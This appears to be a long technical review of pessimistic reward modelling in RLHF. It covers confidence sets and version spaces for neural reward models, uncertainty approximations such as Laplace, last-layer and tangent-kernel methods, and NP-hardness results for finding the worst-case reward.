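*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the discovery of simple paths between separately trained networks, which researchers had expected to be isolated local optima. The training loss stays essentially at zero along these paths. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods did not find such paths reliably, and gives a method that works on a wider range of image networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions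 Causes Grokking* (2026) applied a path-finding method to networks trained to add numbers modulo 97. Accuracy stayed above 99.85 per cent throughout the path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that the low-loss region for this task is a single piece.

Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results for small GPT-2 language models with about 30 million weights. They first matched the hidden units of two trained models to remove harmless differences. Along a straight line between the models, the loss rose 0.18 to 0.45 above the level expected from the endpoints, but along a path with one bend it rose only 0.01 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for networks with one hidden layer and enough units, the perfect fits within an optimizer's limit on weight size form a single piece. The perfect fits in the two-unit example are therefore separate because the network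 is small. Adding enough units joins them, much as the ring joined the two intervals of the one-weight model.

This is encouraging for the search, but it does not make the inner minimization easy. Zhang and colleagues fit their path between two networks they already have, whereas the inner minimization starts with only the fitted reward and must find the other end. As the horseshoe shows, the route there may also lead uphill.

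The loss may also rise too much along these paths. The slack applies to the total log-likelihood, while these experiments report average losses. With 100,000 comparisons, a slack of 100 lets the average loss exceed its minimum by only 0.001. The smallest rise on the bent GPT-2 paths was 0.01. Those models predict text instead of preferences, so the two numbers are comparable only in scale, but the same rise in a reward model's loss would put part of the path well outside the version space.

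## Why is there no usable formula for a neural reward model's confidence set?

The ellipsoid formula for linear rewards requires a confidence set whose shape and radius are known. For a neural reward model, the radius derived from theory is far too large to use, and nobody has described the set's shape.

The inequality L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ still defines the version space exactly, and testing whether a given network belongs to it takes only one pass over the comparisons. But unlike the ellipsoid formula, the inequality doesn't give the farthest point of the set in a chosen direction. Testing points along a line until one fails can miss that point, because the set may have gaps, like the one between −0.9 and 0.9 in the one-weight model.

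Researchers who design preference-training methods mostly take this gap as given. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, write that it is "extremely difficult to construct confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks" and cite a survey rather than a theorem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, describe constructing confidence bounds as "often computationally heavy in general scenarios" and propose a method that does not use them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace the confidence set with several models trained on separate parts of the data. Their guarantee holds only when there are finitely many prompts and responses and the reward's form is unrestricted, so that each response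 can have its own parameter.

### How much slack keeps the true reward?

The slack must be large enough to keep the true reward in the version space, because a wrong reward can, by luck, fit the recorded choices better than the true one. For any single wrong reward, fixed in advance, the probability that its log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by ζ or more is at most e^(−ζ). If the class has M members, the probability that this happens for any of them is at most M e^(−ζ). Setting this bound to δ gives a slack of log(M/δ), which keeps the true reward in the version space with probability at least 1 − δ. For the committee's 1,000 scoring rules and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the slack is about 9.9.

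A class of neural reward models has infinitely many members, so theorists count groups of similar members instead. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, that differ by at most ε. It contains a reward if the reward's predicted preference probabilities lie between the two functions for every pair of responses. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the whole class. Zhan and colleagues set ε to one divided by the number of comparisons, and set the slack to a constant times log(bracketing number / δ).

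For linear rewards, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most of order d log(BR/ε), where d is the number of features, and B and R bound the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and BR = 1, this is about 47,000, ignoring constants. A much smaller slack would be enough. The textbook calculation that gave 1.92 for one unknown gives about 2,100 for 4,096 unknowns. But that calculation assumes a single best fit, a log-likelihood that is nearly quadratic around it, and many more comparisons than unknowns. A network with a billion weights and 100,000 comparisons does not meet these conditions.

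The simplest way to count neural networks is to restrict each weight to a grid of values. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that moving each weight by a small amount changes the network's output by at most that amount times a factor that depends on the network's size. A fine enough grid therefore contains a close approximation to every network in the class. With 1,000 grid values for each of a billion weights, there are 1,000 to the power of a billion combinations, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 7 billion.

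More careful counting doesn't help much. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the closely related covering number, the smallest number of functions that come within ε of every member of a class. For fully connected networks with width W, depth D and weights no larger than B, they proved that its logarithm is at most a constant times

W²D log((W + 1)^D B^D / ε)

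They also proved a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for networks at least 60 units wide and 60 layers deep. W²D is roughly the number of weights in such a network, so any slack computed by counting the whole class is at least on the order of the number of weights.

### A coin flip passes the test

Suppose a reward model has a billion weights and people have made 100,000 comparisons. A reward that gives every response the same score assigns probability ½ to each outcome, so its log-likelihood is 100,000 × log ½, or about −69,000. No reward can have a log-likelihood above zero, so the best-fitting reward's log-likelihood is at most about 69,000 higher.

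A slack of one billion, which leaves out the logarithmic factor, is more than 14,000 times this gap. The version space therefore includes a reward that has learned nothing from the data, as well as much worse ones. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, a reward that ranks every pair backwards by the full 10 points has a log-likelihood of about −1,000,000 and is still well within the slack. The version space is then the entire reward class, so the inner minimum does not depend on what people chose.

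These sizes are realistic. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared uncertainty methods for reward models, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and data sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. Some of the models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Even on 26 million pairs, the log-likelihood of a model that guesses by coin flip would be only 18 million units below that of a perfect fit.

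Zhan and colleagues' guarantee is also uninformative at this scale. Its bound on the policy's shortfall contains the square root of the ratio of the log bracketing number to the number of comparisons. With a log bracketing number of a billion and 100,000 comparisons, that square root is 100, so the bound exceeds the largest possible reward difference.

This slack is only an upper bound on what is needed. A slack is valid if, with high probability, it exceeds L(r̂) − L(r*), the amount by which the best fit beats the true reward r*. That amount could be far below a billion, and in this example it cannot exceed 69,000 unless the true reward predicts the choices worse than a coin flip. But nobody knows the smallest valid slack for a realistic neural reward class, and the learner can't measure it without the true reward. An engineer can pick a smaller number that gives sensible results, but then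 the theorem no longer guarantees that the set contains the true reward.

### Networks that can fit anything

When a network is flexible enough to fit every recorded choice, even the smallest valid slack is large. If annotators choose the better response 70 per cent of the time on each of 100,000 different pairs, the true reward has a log-likelihood of about −61,000, because it does not determine which 30,000 choices will go the other way. A network that memorizes all the choices has a log-likelihood near zero. The slack must therefore be at least about 61,000 to include the true reward, but a slack that large also admits a reward that fits 12,000 of the comparisons perfectly and assigns even odds to the other 88,000.

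Stopping training early keeps the fitted reward model from memorizing the data, but the version space still contains all the memorizing networks that training never reached.

Such a class also makes the inner minimization easy but useless. We can assign a very low score to a response that nobody compared, and train a network on the real comparisons together with that score. If the network can fit both, it belongs to the version space even with zero slack. Ordinary training has then found the worst case for that response, but this is just the lowest score the class allows.

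In the three-response example, this happened to C, which had no connection to A or B. With an unrestricted network, it can happen even to a copy of A with one word changed. Every policy that writes new text then has roughly the same very bad worst case, so the cautious learner does best by repeating responses from the data set.

The worst case is informative only if the class of rewards is restricted. The obvious restriction is to ban rewards that change sharply between similar responses, but a strict limit on steepness may exclude networks that work well. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks that fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well can be the sum of a smooth function and narrow spikes at the training points. For large networks, nobody has a restriction that is known to keep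 the true reward and also gives a formula.

### Replacing the set with an ellipsoid

Researchers who want a formula usually approximate the set near the trained weights θ̂. The Laplace approximation replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic function that has the same peak and curvature:

L(θ̂ + δ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a change in the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of −L at θ̂. The condition for membership becomes δᵀHδ ≤ 2ζ, which describes an ellipsoid. If the policy's relative value is also close to linear in the weights, with gradient g, the earlier formula gives

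worst case ≈ value at θ̂ − √(2ζ · gᵀH⁻¹g)

This approximation is accurate if L is nearly quadratic and the value nearly linear over the whole version space. In the one-weight model, 500 comparisons give a curvature of about 393 at w = 1. With a slack of 2, the approximate set runs from 0.90 to 1.10, which almost perfectly matches the true interval around 1. But the approximation omits the other interval, around −1, so it gives a worst case of 0.90 when the true one is −1.1.

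Large networks add two practical problems. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a billion weights give 10¹⁸ entries. Also, in the usual approximation to H, each comparison adds curvature in at most one direction, so 100,000 comparisons leave nearly all of the billion directions flat. Engineers then add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so the ellipsoid's width in the flat directions depends only on their choice of λ, not on the data.

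A Bayesian version treats the ellipsoid as the outline of a Gaussian distribution over rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward from such a distribution, μ − σ²/(2τ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. This removes the need to tune the amount of caution, but it doesn't solve the original problem of getting a trustworthy σ² from a neural network.

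### Treating the last layer as the whole model

The most common way to shrink H is to freeze every layer except the last. The reward is then linear in the remaining weights, with the output z of the frozen layers as its features. *RewardUQ* gives the resulting uncertainty for a response as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where

H = Σ σ′(r⁺ − r⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons, and the plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected responses. The factor σ′, the slope of the preference curve, gives more weight to pairs whose two responses the model scores similarly. The computation is small because *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to a final layer of about 512 parameters, for which H has about 262,000 entries.

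All the results for linear rewards hold here if the true reward is a linear function of the frozen features. If it isn't, the set can be badly overconfident. Suppose the features record an answer's tone and length but not whether its facts are right. Two answers with the same tone and length then have identical features, so every reward in the set scores them equally. The formula gives zero uncertainty about the difference in their rewards, even if the preference data contains no comparisons between true and false answers.

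Some methods simplify the set further. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the ellipsoid with a ball around the last layer's weights. For each response, it computes the smallest change in the weights that would move the response's score from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. The size of this change is the difference between the response's score and the average score, divided by the distance between its features and the average features. The formula is exact for the ball and takes little compute, but the ball does not depend on where the comparisons lie in feature space. In the earlier example with two features, it would allow equal errors in both, although 100 comparisons constrained one feature and only four constrained the other.

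### Linearizing the whole network

A tangent-kernel approximation keeps all the weights but replaces the network with its best linear approximation at θ̂:

r(θ; y) ≈ r(θ̂; y) + J(y) · (θ − θ̂)

J(y) is the gradient of response y's score with respect to the weights. The approximate reward is linear, with one feature for each weight. The similarity between two responses is J(y) · J(y′), the neural tangent kernel. The formula for kernel methods then gives a penalty without a search over the weights.

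This linear approximation has a theoretical basis. Wilson and colleagues recount a 2018 result by Jacot and colleagues that when a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training, so the network behaves like a linear model. In networks of ordinary width, the gradients change as the weights move, and the approximation is only reliable near θ̂. In the one-weight model, it replaces the gap w² between A and B with 2w − 1. The allowed weights then run from about 0.91 to 1.11, which leaves out the interval around −1, as the Laplace approximation did.

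Wilson and colleagues found that the last layer alone measures uncertainty about as well as the full linearization, even though the full version also lets the features vary. In their theory, which covers randomly initialized networks, the full version did better only when the number of data points far exceeded the network's width, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version matched the full one with much less computation, and often did about as well as a group of separately trained networks. They conclude that the uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

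This agreement is a weak check on the worst case because both approximations start from the same trained network, so both can miss a distant network that fits equally well. Comparing separately trained networks is also a weak check, since they can all miss the same good fits, as Schweighofer and colleagues found in a small test problem.

### How well do recent intervals work?

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) builds confidence intervals on frozen features and allows annotators to differ in reliability. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true reward 92 to 95 per cent of the time. The simulated reward was linear in three known features, so the simulations tested the statistical method but not the assumption that a real reward is linear in known features.

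They then used 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and about 42,000 comparisons from PRISM, holding out a fifth of the comparisons. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. For two answers to a request for a cocktail recipe, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so they judged the first answer better.

These intervals are probably wider than they need to be. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two answers' rewards because different language models wrote the answers. But the same estimated weights score both answers, so many of the errors cancel. Two answers with identical features have the same reward under any weights, yet adding the variances would still give the difference in their rewards an interval of positive width. The ellipsoid formula avoids this problem because it takes the difference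 in features as its input.

They also used the lower ends of the intervals for single answers to choose the best of 20 to 128 candidates, and scored the choices with a separate, larger reward model. Across four selection rules and five numbers of candidates, the cautious version scored higher in 17 of 20 cases. With the simplest rule, it scored higher every time, by 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. This suggests that even a rough penalty can be useful, but the gains are small and the scores came from another reward model.

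*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that existing methods performed inconsistently across three preference data sets. Its own method, which sets intervals to miss 10 per cent of the time, had the lowest errors on all three when it kept only the least uncertain half of its predictions. In one case, the average absolute error on that half fell from 0.052 to 0.016. But such calibration usually requires new responses to resemble those used to set the intervals, and training a policy changes the responses.

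*RewardUQ* tested a last-layer Laplace approximation against two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Laplace method scored highest in most settings, but a group of small networks on top of frozen features beat it on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered a lot. Methods with frozen features did well when the features came from a model already trained to predict preferences, but did worse than methods that adjusted the whole network when the features came from a general language model. This fits Wilson and colleagues' result, since they took their features from networks already trained on the task.

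All the methods' bounds on preference probabilities had an average error below 0.01. But this measure counts an error only when a bound falls on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so very wide bounds get a perfect score. The study also used a fixed benchmark and left out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the intervals still hold for responses that a policy has learned to produce because the reward model overrates them.

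## Is finding the worst reward provably hard?

Finding the worst reward is NP-hard for some reward classes, including neural networks with only three nodes. One way to prove this is to show that a fast method for finding the worst reward could also train networks for which training is known to be NP-hard. Another is to build a class that is trivial to fit but whose worst member is hard to find. No published theorem appears to directly cover finding the worst reward consistent with preference data, and the two arguments below are short derivations from published results about related problems.

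### A consistency question with one extra requirement

In its yes-or-no form, the inner minimization asks, for a response y, a baseline response y₀ and a number v, whether the reward class has a member r with

L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ and r(y) − r(y₀) ≤ v

The second condition adds one requirement to those that define the version space, much as an extra training example would. Each such question halves the interval that could contain the lowest value, so twelve are enough to find it to within 0.001 if all reward differences lie between −2 and 2. For a policy that gives many different responses, the second condition applies to its average reward relative to the reference.

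Computer scientists studied the same question for classifiers long before RLHF. A concept is a rule that labels every example positive or negative, and the version space is the set of concepts that label all the training examples correctly. Mitchell proposed in 1982 representing this space by its most general and most specific members, but for many simple classes the number of these members grows exponentially with the number of examples. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, showed that a learner can instead work directly from the training data if it can quickly solve the consistency problem, which asks whether any concept in the class fits a given sample.

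For example, to check whether every concept that fits the data labels a new example positive, we add the example with a negative label and ask whether any concept fits the enlarged sample. If none does, every concept that fits the original data labels the example positive. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, prove that reasoning with version spaces is tractable if and only if the consistency problem has an efficient algorithm. Their tractable classes include halfspaces, which label an example by which side of a flat boundary it falls on.

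Unlike in this setting, people's choices in preference data conflict, so the version space must include rewards that fit the data imperfectly. But the equivalence suggests looking for hardness in classes whose consistency problem is hard, such as small neural networks.

### Using a worst-reward solver to train a network

Suppose the reward model is a threshold network. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Every response therefore has a reward of +1 or −1, except for a baseline response, which has a reward of 0 under every network in the class.

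A training example pairs a response x with a label, +1 or −1. We turn it into a comparison in which x beats the baseline if the label is +1 and loses to it if the label is −1. A network that gives x the right label assigns the recorded choice a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, and a network that gives the wrong label assigns it σ(−1), about 0.27. The difference in log-likelihood is

log σ(1) − log σ(−1) = 1

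Each wrong label therefore adds exactly one to the loss. If some network fits the whole sample, a slack of ½ keeps exactly the networks that make no mistakes.

Now suppose we have a fast solver for the inner minimization, which returns the worst reward and its value. We can use it to decide whether any network in the class fits a given sample:

1. Start with no comparisons, and let r̂ be any network in the class.
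2. Take the next example, a response x with its label. If the label is −1, give the solver a policy that always answers x and a reference that always answers with the baseline. The solver returns −1 if some network in the version space gives x the label −1, and +1 if none does.
3. If the label is +1, swap the policy and the reference. The lowest value of the baseline relative to x is minus the highest reward of x, so the solver returns −1 if some network in the version space gives x the label +1.
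4. If no network in the version space gives x the right label, stop, because no network fits the sample. Otherwise add the comparison to the data, let r̂ be the network that the solver returned, and go back to step 2.

If the procedure gets through all the examples, the last network fits the whole sample. The procedure calls the solver at most m times for m examples, so a polynomial-time solver would let it decide in polynomial time whether a threshold network can fit a sample.

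At every step, r̂ fits all the comparisons recorded so far, so it is a maximum-likelihood reward for the data the solver receives. The inner minimization is therefore as hard as training, even for a learner that already has a reward that fits its data perfectly.

The argument also works with a larger slack. Suppose 100 people compare each response x with the baseline, and 73 of them choose in line with the label, as the preference model predicts. A wrong label then raises the loss by 73 − 27 = 46 units, so the same procedure works for any slack below 46. More comparisons per response allow a still larger slack.

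### Why three nodes are enough

Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that deciding whether a three-node threshold network can fit a sample is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). In this network, two hidden nodes each receive n yes-or-no inputs, and an output node combines their results. This result and the procedure above together imply that the inner minimization is NP-hard for three-node reward models.

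Their proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into training data. The puzzle gives a set of elements and a list of its subsets, and asks whether we can divide the elements into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. Each element becomes an input. The sample contains:

- a positive example with every input off
- for each element, a negative example with only that input on
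- for each listed subset, a positive example with exactly that subset's inputs on.

Suppose there are three elements and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Dividing the elements into {1, 3} and {2} solves the puzzle and also gives a network that fits the sample. One hidden node rejects the examples with only input 1 or only input 3 on, the other rejects the example with only input 2 on, and the output node accepts an example only if both hidden nodes do. Both hidden nodes can accept the two subset examples because each subset has one element from each group.

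The translation also works in the other direction. If one hidden node accepts the all-off example but rejects each element of a subset alone, it must also reject the subset's example, because each of those inputs lowers the node's sum enough to cause rejection and several together lower it further. A network that fits the sample therefore cannot use the same node to reject all the elements of a listed subset, so its two hidden nodes give a valid division. If we add the subset {1, 3} to the list, the puzzle has no solution, and no network whose output node requires both hidden nodes to accept can fit the sample. Blum and Rivest add six examples on three further inputs to rule out every other way of combining the hidden nodes.

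For a reward model, the inputs could be features of a response, such as whether it contains a joke or a citation, where people dislike each feature on its own but like certain combinations. A three-node network is far too small to be a practical reward model, but the problem is already hard at that size.

Blum and Rivest also found that a different model can make training easy. For one version of their network, a single threshold node that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any sample the network can fit, and it can be trained in polynomial time. This works less well for the inner minimization, because a larger class can contain more rewards that fit the data perfectly, so its worst case may be lower. The minimum over the larger class is still a valid lower bound, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

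### ReLU networks

Modern networks usually have smoother units than thresholds, and many theoretical results concern ReLUs. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the best-fitting weights for even a single ReLU is NP-hard when no weights fit the sample exactly. The proof is a reduction from the set cover problem, which asks whether a limited number of subsets can cover a whole set.

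Deciding whether a network can fit the data exactly is easy with one ReLU but NP-hard with any fixed number of hidden ReLUs from two upwards, if the number of inputs can grow. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that the problem remains NP-hard with only two inputs, if the number of hidden units can grow. In their construction, an exact fit requires ridges that can run at only a few angles, and the choice of angles encodes the solution to a logic puzzle. Their result also rules out efficient methods that guarantee an error within some multiple of the smallest possible error, because when the smallest error is zero, such a method would have to find an exact fit.

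If the numbers of inputs d and hidden units k are both fixed, an algorithm by Arora and colleagues finds the best fit to n examples in time proportional to 2ᵏ nᵈᵏ, ignoring smaller factors. This is polynomial in n, but with 100 examples, two inputs and ten hidden units, 2ᵏ nᵈᵏ is already about 10⁴³. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) extend the polynomial-time cases to fixed-size networks with several hidden layers, as long as each hidden unit feeds into at most one other unit. They also show how to convert any fixed-size ReLU architecture into one that is trainable in polynomial time and at least as expressive. As with Blum and Rivest's alternative model, the converted architecture may represent additional rewards that lower the worst case.

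Exact training may be harder than any problem in NP. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves that, for general architectures, exact training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Such problems are probably not in NP, because a solution may take too many digits to write down. The inner minimization is in NP only if a suitable reward has weights short enough to read and check quickly.

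The same paper lists hardness results for networks of sigmoid units, including a single unit. A linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model also passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid, yet it is easy to fit. The difference is the measure of error, since the log-likelihood is concave in the weights and other measures need not be. Hardness can therefore depend on the measure of error as well as the model.

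Part of the argument for threshold networks carries over to ReLU rewards. With zero slack, every reward in the version space is a best fit to the data, including the worst one, so a solver that starts from the data alone has to train the network to find it. Preference data can also encode the numerical labels used in the ReLU results. The likelihood is highest at a reward of 0 for a response that people choose over the baseline exactly half the time, and at a reward of log 2 for one they choose two-thirds of the time. When the choice frequencies match the labels of a hard sample in this way, the solver has to decide whether a network fits those labels exactly.

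The stronger claim, that the problem stays hard for a learner that already has r̂, does not carry over in the same way, because the step-by-step procedure relies on having only two possible labels. A ReLU reward can also take values between the lowest and highest rewards the solver finds for a response, and the solver's output does not show which of these values are possible.

This kind of hardness does not arise for very wide networks. Froese and Hertrich note that a network with at least as many hidden ReLUs as examples can fit any sample exactly, as long as identical inputs have identical labels. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an exact fit when the first hidden layer is wide enough. The answer to the consistency question is then always yes, and the worst case is easy to find but uninformative, as with the memorizing networks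 in the previous section. Training hardness therefore applies to reward models that are small or restricted enough for the data to rule something out.

### A class that is trivial to fit but hard to search

The inner minimization can be NP-hard even when fitting the data is trivial. To show this, we build a reward class from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. The formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete.

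The class has one reward function for each of the 2ⁿ assignments. Of the three responses, A, B and C, people have compared only A with B.

| Response | Reward if the assignment satisfies the formula | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 |

All the rewards agree about A and B, so they have the same log-likelihood and each one maximizes it. The version space is therefore the whole class for any slack, including zero. Training only requires picking any assignment, and scoring a response is also fast because it just involves checking the formula's clauses.

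Suppose the policy always answers C and the reference always answers B. The policy's worst-case value is then −1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so a single call to a fast solver for this value would decide 3-SAT. An approximate solver would also suffice if its error is below ½.

A network can represent this class. When the input is C, first-layer unit i outputs 1 if its weight wᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, which gives variable i a truth value. Later layers check the clauses using fixed weights, so only the n first-layer weights are trainable. Small changes to these weights almost never change the output, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent doesn't update them.

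More comparisons of A with B would not help, since they never distinguish between assignments. Comparisons that include C would help, but fitting them could require finding a satisfying assignment. A training procedure that reliably fit any data, including invented examples, would therefore also find satisfying assignments.

### Related hardness theorems

The class above adapts a construction by Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, who study learners that choose actions and observe their rewards. They prove that it is NP-hard to compute coverage, a measure of how well data from one policy can predict the value of another. For two reward functions g and g′, they calculate

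(average of g − g′ under the target policy)² / (ε + average of (g − g′)² under the data policy)

Coverage is measured by the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions in the class, and a high value means poor coverage. The value is high when two functions nearly agree on the data but differ on the target, which is also when a cautious learner's worst case is most severe.

Qin and Zhang's class is defined on two actions, a₀ and a₁, and has one function for each assignment. Each of these functions gives a₀ a reward of 1. It gives a₁ a reward of 0 if its assignment satisfies the formula and 1 otherwise. The class also contains the zero function. The data come from a₁ and the target is a₀, so a function can match the zero function on the data and differ from it on the target only if its assignment satisfies the formula. Coverage is above 2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most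 1 if it is not. To get the preference example, we drop the zero function, let a₀ be B and let a₁ be C. The gaps between the two responses are the same as in the table.

For several simpler classes, Qin and Zhang replace coverage with an upper bound that is quick to compute. This is similar to the ellipsoid formula for linear rewards.

Another of their propositions concerns the choice of which actions to try. The actions are the 2ⁿ assignments to a formula's n variables, and the class has only two reward functions. One is zero everywhere, and the other gives a reward of 1 to every satisfying assignment. The most informative choice concentrates on satisfying assignments, so finding it means solving the formula. Finding the worse of two rewards is trivial, so this result is about the difficulty of searching for actions rather than rewards.

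Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, study a learner that tries actions one at a time to find the best one. The reward of one special action encodes a formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the reward of a particular satisfying assignment can reveal which other action is best. A learner with unlimited computing power can try the special action, solve the formula, and then try the assignment, so it needs only two queries to find the best action. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learner can reliably find the best action unless RP = NP (explained below).

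Efficient algorithms can fit a function in Brukhim and colleagues' class to any set of observations, predict rewards as observations arrive, and find the best action of a known function. In the A, B and C example, fitting is easy only for comparisons between A and B. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that good training algorithms do not always make decisions easy. But their learner chooses its own data and looks for the best action, while a cautious learner has fixed comparisons and looks for the worst reward.

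The published result closest in form concerns uncertain environments. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proves that it is NP-hard to find the environment in which a fixed policy does worst relative to a baseline policy. This problem is the inner minimization with an unknown environment in place of an unknown reward. It can be solved in polynomial time if the learner knows exactly how the environment behaves under the baseline policy.

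That proof does not apply to text generation, where the environment is known. It is more relevant to the general form of FREEHAND, which also minimizes over models of the environment.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, show how narrow the easy cases can be in another worst-case problem. In their setting, each hypothesis specifies only a set of possible outcome distributions for each action, and an adversary picks from that set in every round. They give a polynomial-time learner for linear rewards when the actions and outcomes each fill a ball and linear equations link the two. They also prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard. As with reward models, linearity and simple shapes make the computation tractable, but their learner must learn the adversary's limits through repeated play.

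Some further results concern choosing a policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an optimistic learner may have to maximize a convex exploration bonus, which is NP-hard in general. A pessimistic learner with linear rewards avoids this difficulty because it subtracts a similar term instead of adding it. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) studies a problem that doesn't involve finding a worst reward. It proves that finding a nearly optimal policy in that problem can be NP-hard even when the values of the policies under consideration are linear in known features.

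*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies pessimism over a version space of rewards, but its negative result is statistical. It defines a response's cautious reward as the lowest reward that any member of the version space assigns to it. In one of the paper's examples, both available responses have a cautious reward of 0, so the cautious rule cannot pick out the good one, even with unlimited computing power.

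### Hard cases and typical cases

The arguments for three-node networks and for the A, B and C example, along with Qin and Zhang's result on coverage, rule out a polynomial-time solver only if P ≠ NP. Qin and Zhang's result on choosing actions and the theorem by Brukhim and colleagues assume RP ≠ NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomized algorithm accepts at least half the time when the answer is "yes" and never accepts when the answer is "no". Repeating the algorithm 20 times reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to less than one in a million.

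Every problem in P is also in RP, and every problem in RP is also in NP, so a proof that RP ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ NP. Since P versus NP is still open, both assumptions remain unproved.

Even if both are true, NP-hardness only describes how difficulty grows over an infinite family of problems, so it gives no minimum number of steps for one reward model of a given size. Typical problems can also be much easier than the hardest ones. Satisfiability solvers routinely handle very large formulas from checking computer chips, although the general problem is NP-complete.

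Neural network training has turned out this way. Blum and Rivest thought their theorem supported the view that training is intrinsically difficult, and noted that training methods were then very slow. Engineers now train networks with billions of weights, although the theorem is still true. The theorem's hard samples encode set-splitting puzzles, and real data have no particular reason to resemble them. If the reduction from training were the only evidence against a fast solver, we would have little reason to expect the inner minimization to be harder in practice than training.

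The A, B and C example shows that finding the worst reward can be NP-hard even when training is trivial. But the example is just as artificial, because its reward class has a formula built into it. To show that the problem is hard for typical reward models, researchers would need a theorem about networks trained on realistic comparisons, or experiments in which they know the true worst case and can measure how often a search misses it, and they have neither for large neural reward models.

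## Does a reliable training procedure make the worst reward computable?

If training always found the best fit, a learner could accurately estimate the worst reward for any single response by retraining the reward model many times with an invented example in the data. For a policy that gives many different responses, this method also works when the reward class is convex. For other classes, it can return a value well below the true worst case. Real training does not always find the best fit, and adding the invented example can make it fail.

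### Retraining with an invented example

The data given to a training oracle can include invented records. To find out how low a response's reward can go, the learner adds a record in which the response did very badly, and retrains. It then checks how much worse the new reward fits the real data. The learner increases the invented record's weight if the fit is still within the slack, and decreases it otherwise.

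Foster, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles*, built this into an algorithm for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a situation before each choice and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their oracle minimizes squared error, and their version space contains every function whose error is within a tolerance β of the smallest. For a precision of α, the search for an action's lowest reward runs as follows:

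1. Train on the real data alone, and note the error. The invented record's weight is zero here, which is the lower end of the search.
2. Add a record that the action earned −1, which is below any possible reward. Give it a weight of β/α, the upper end of the search, and retrain.
3. Retrain with a weight halfway between the two ends. If the error on the real data has risen by β or more, this weight becomes the new upper end. Otherwise it becomes the new lower end.
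4. Repeat step 3 until the two ends, or the rewards they produce, are nearly equal. Return the reward at the upper end.

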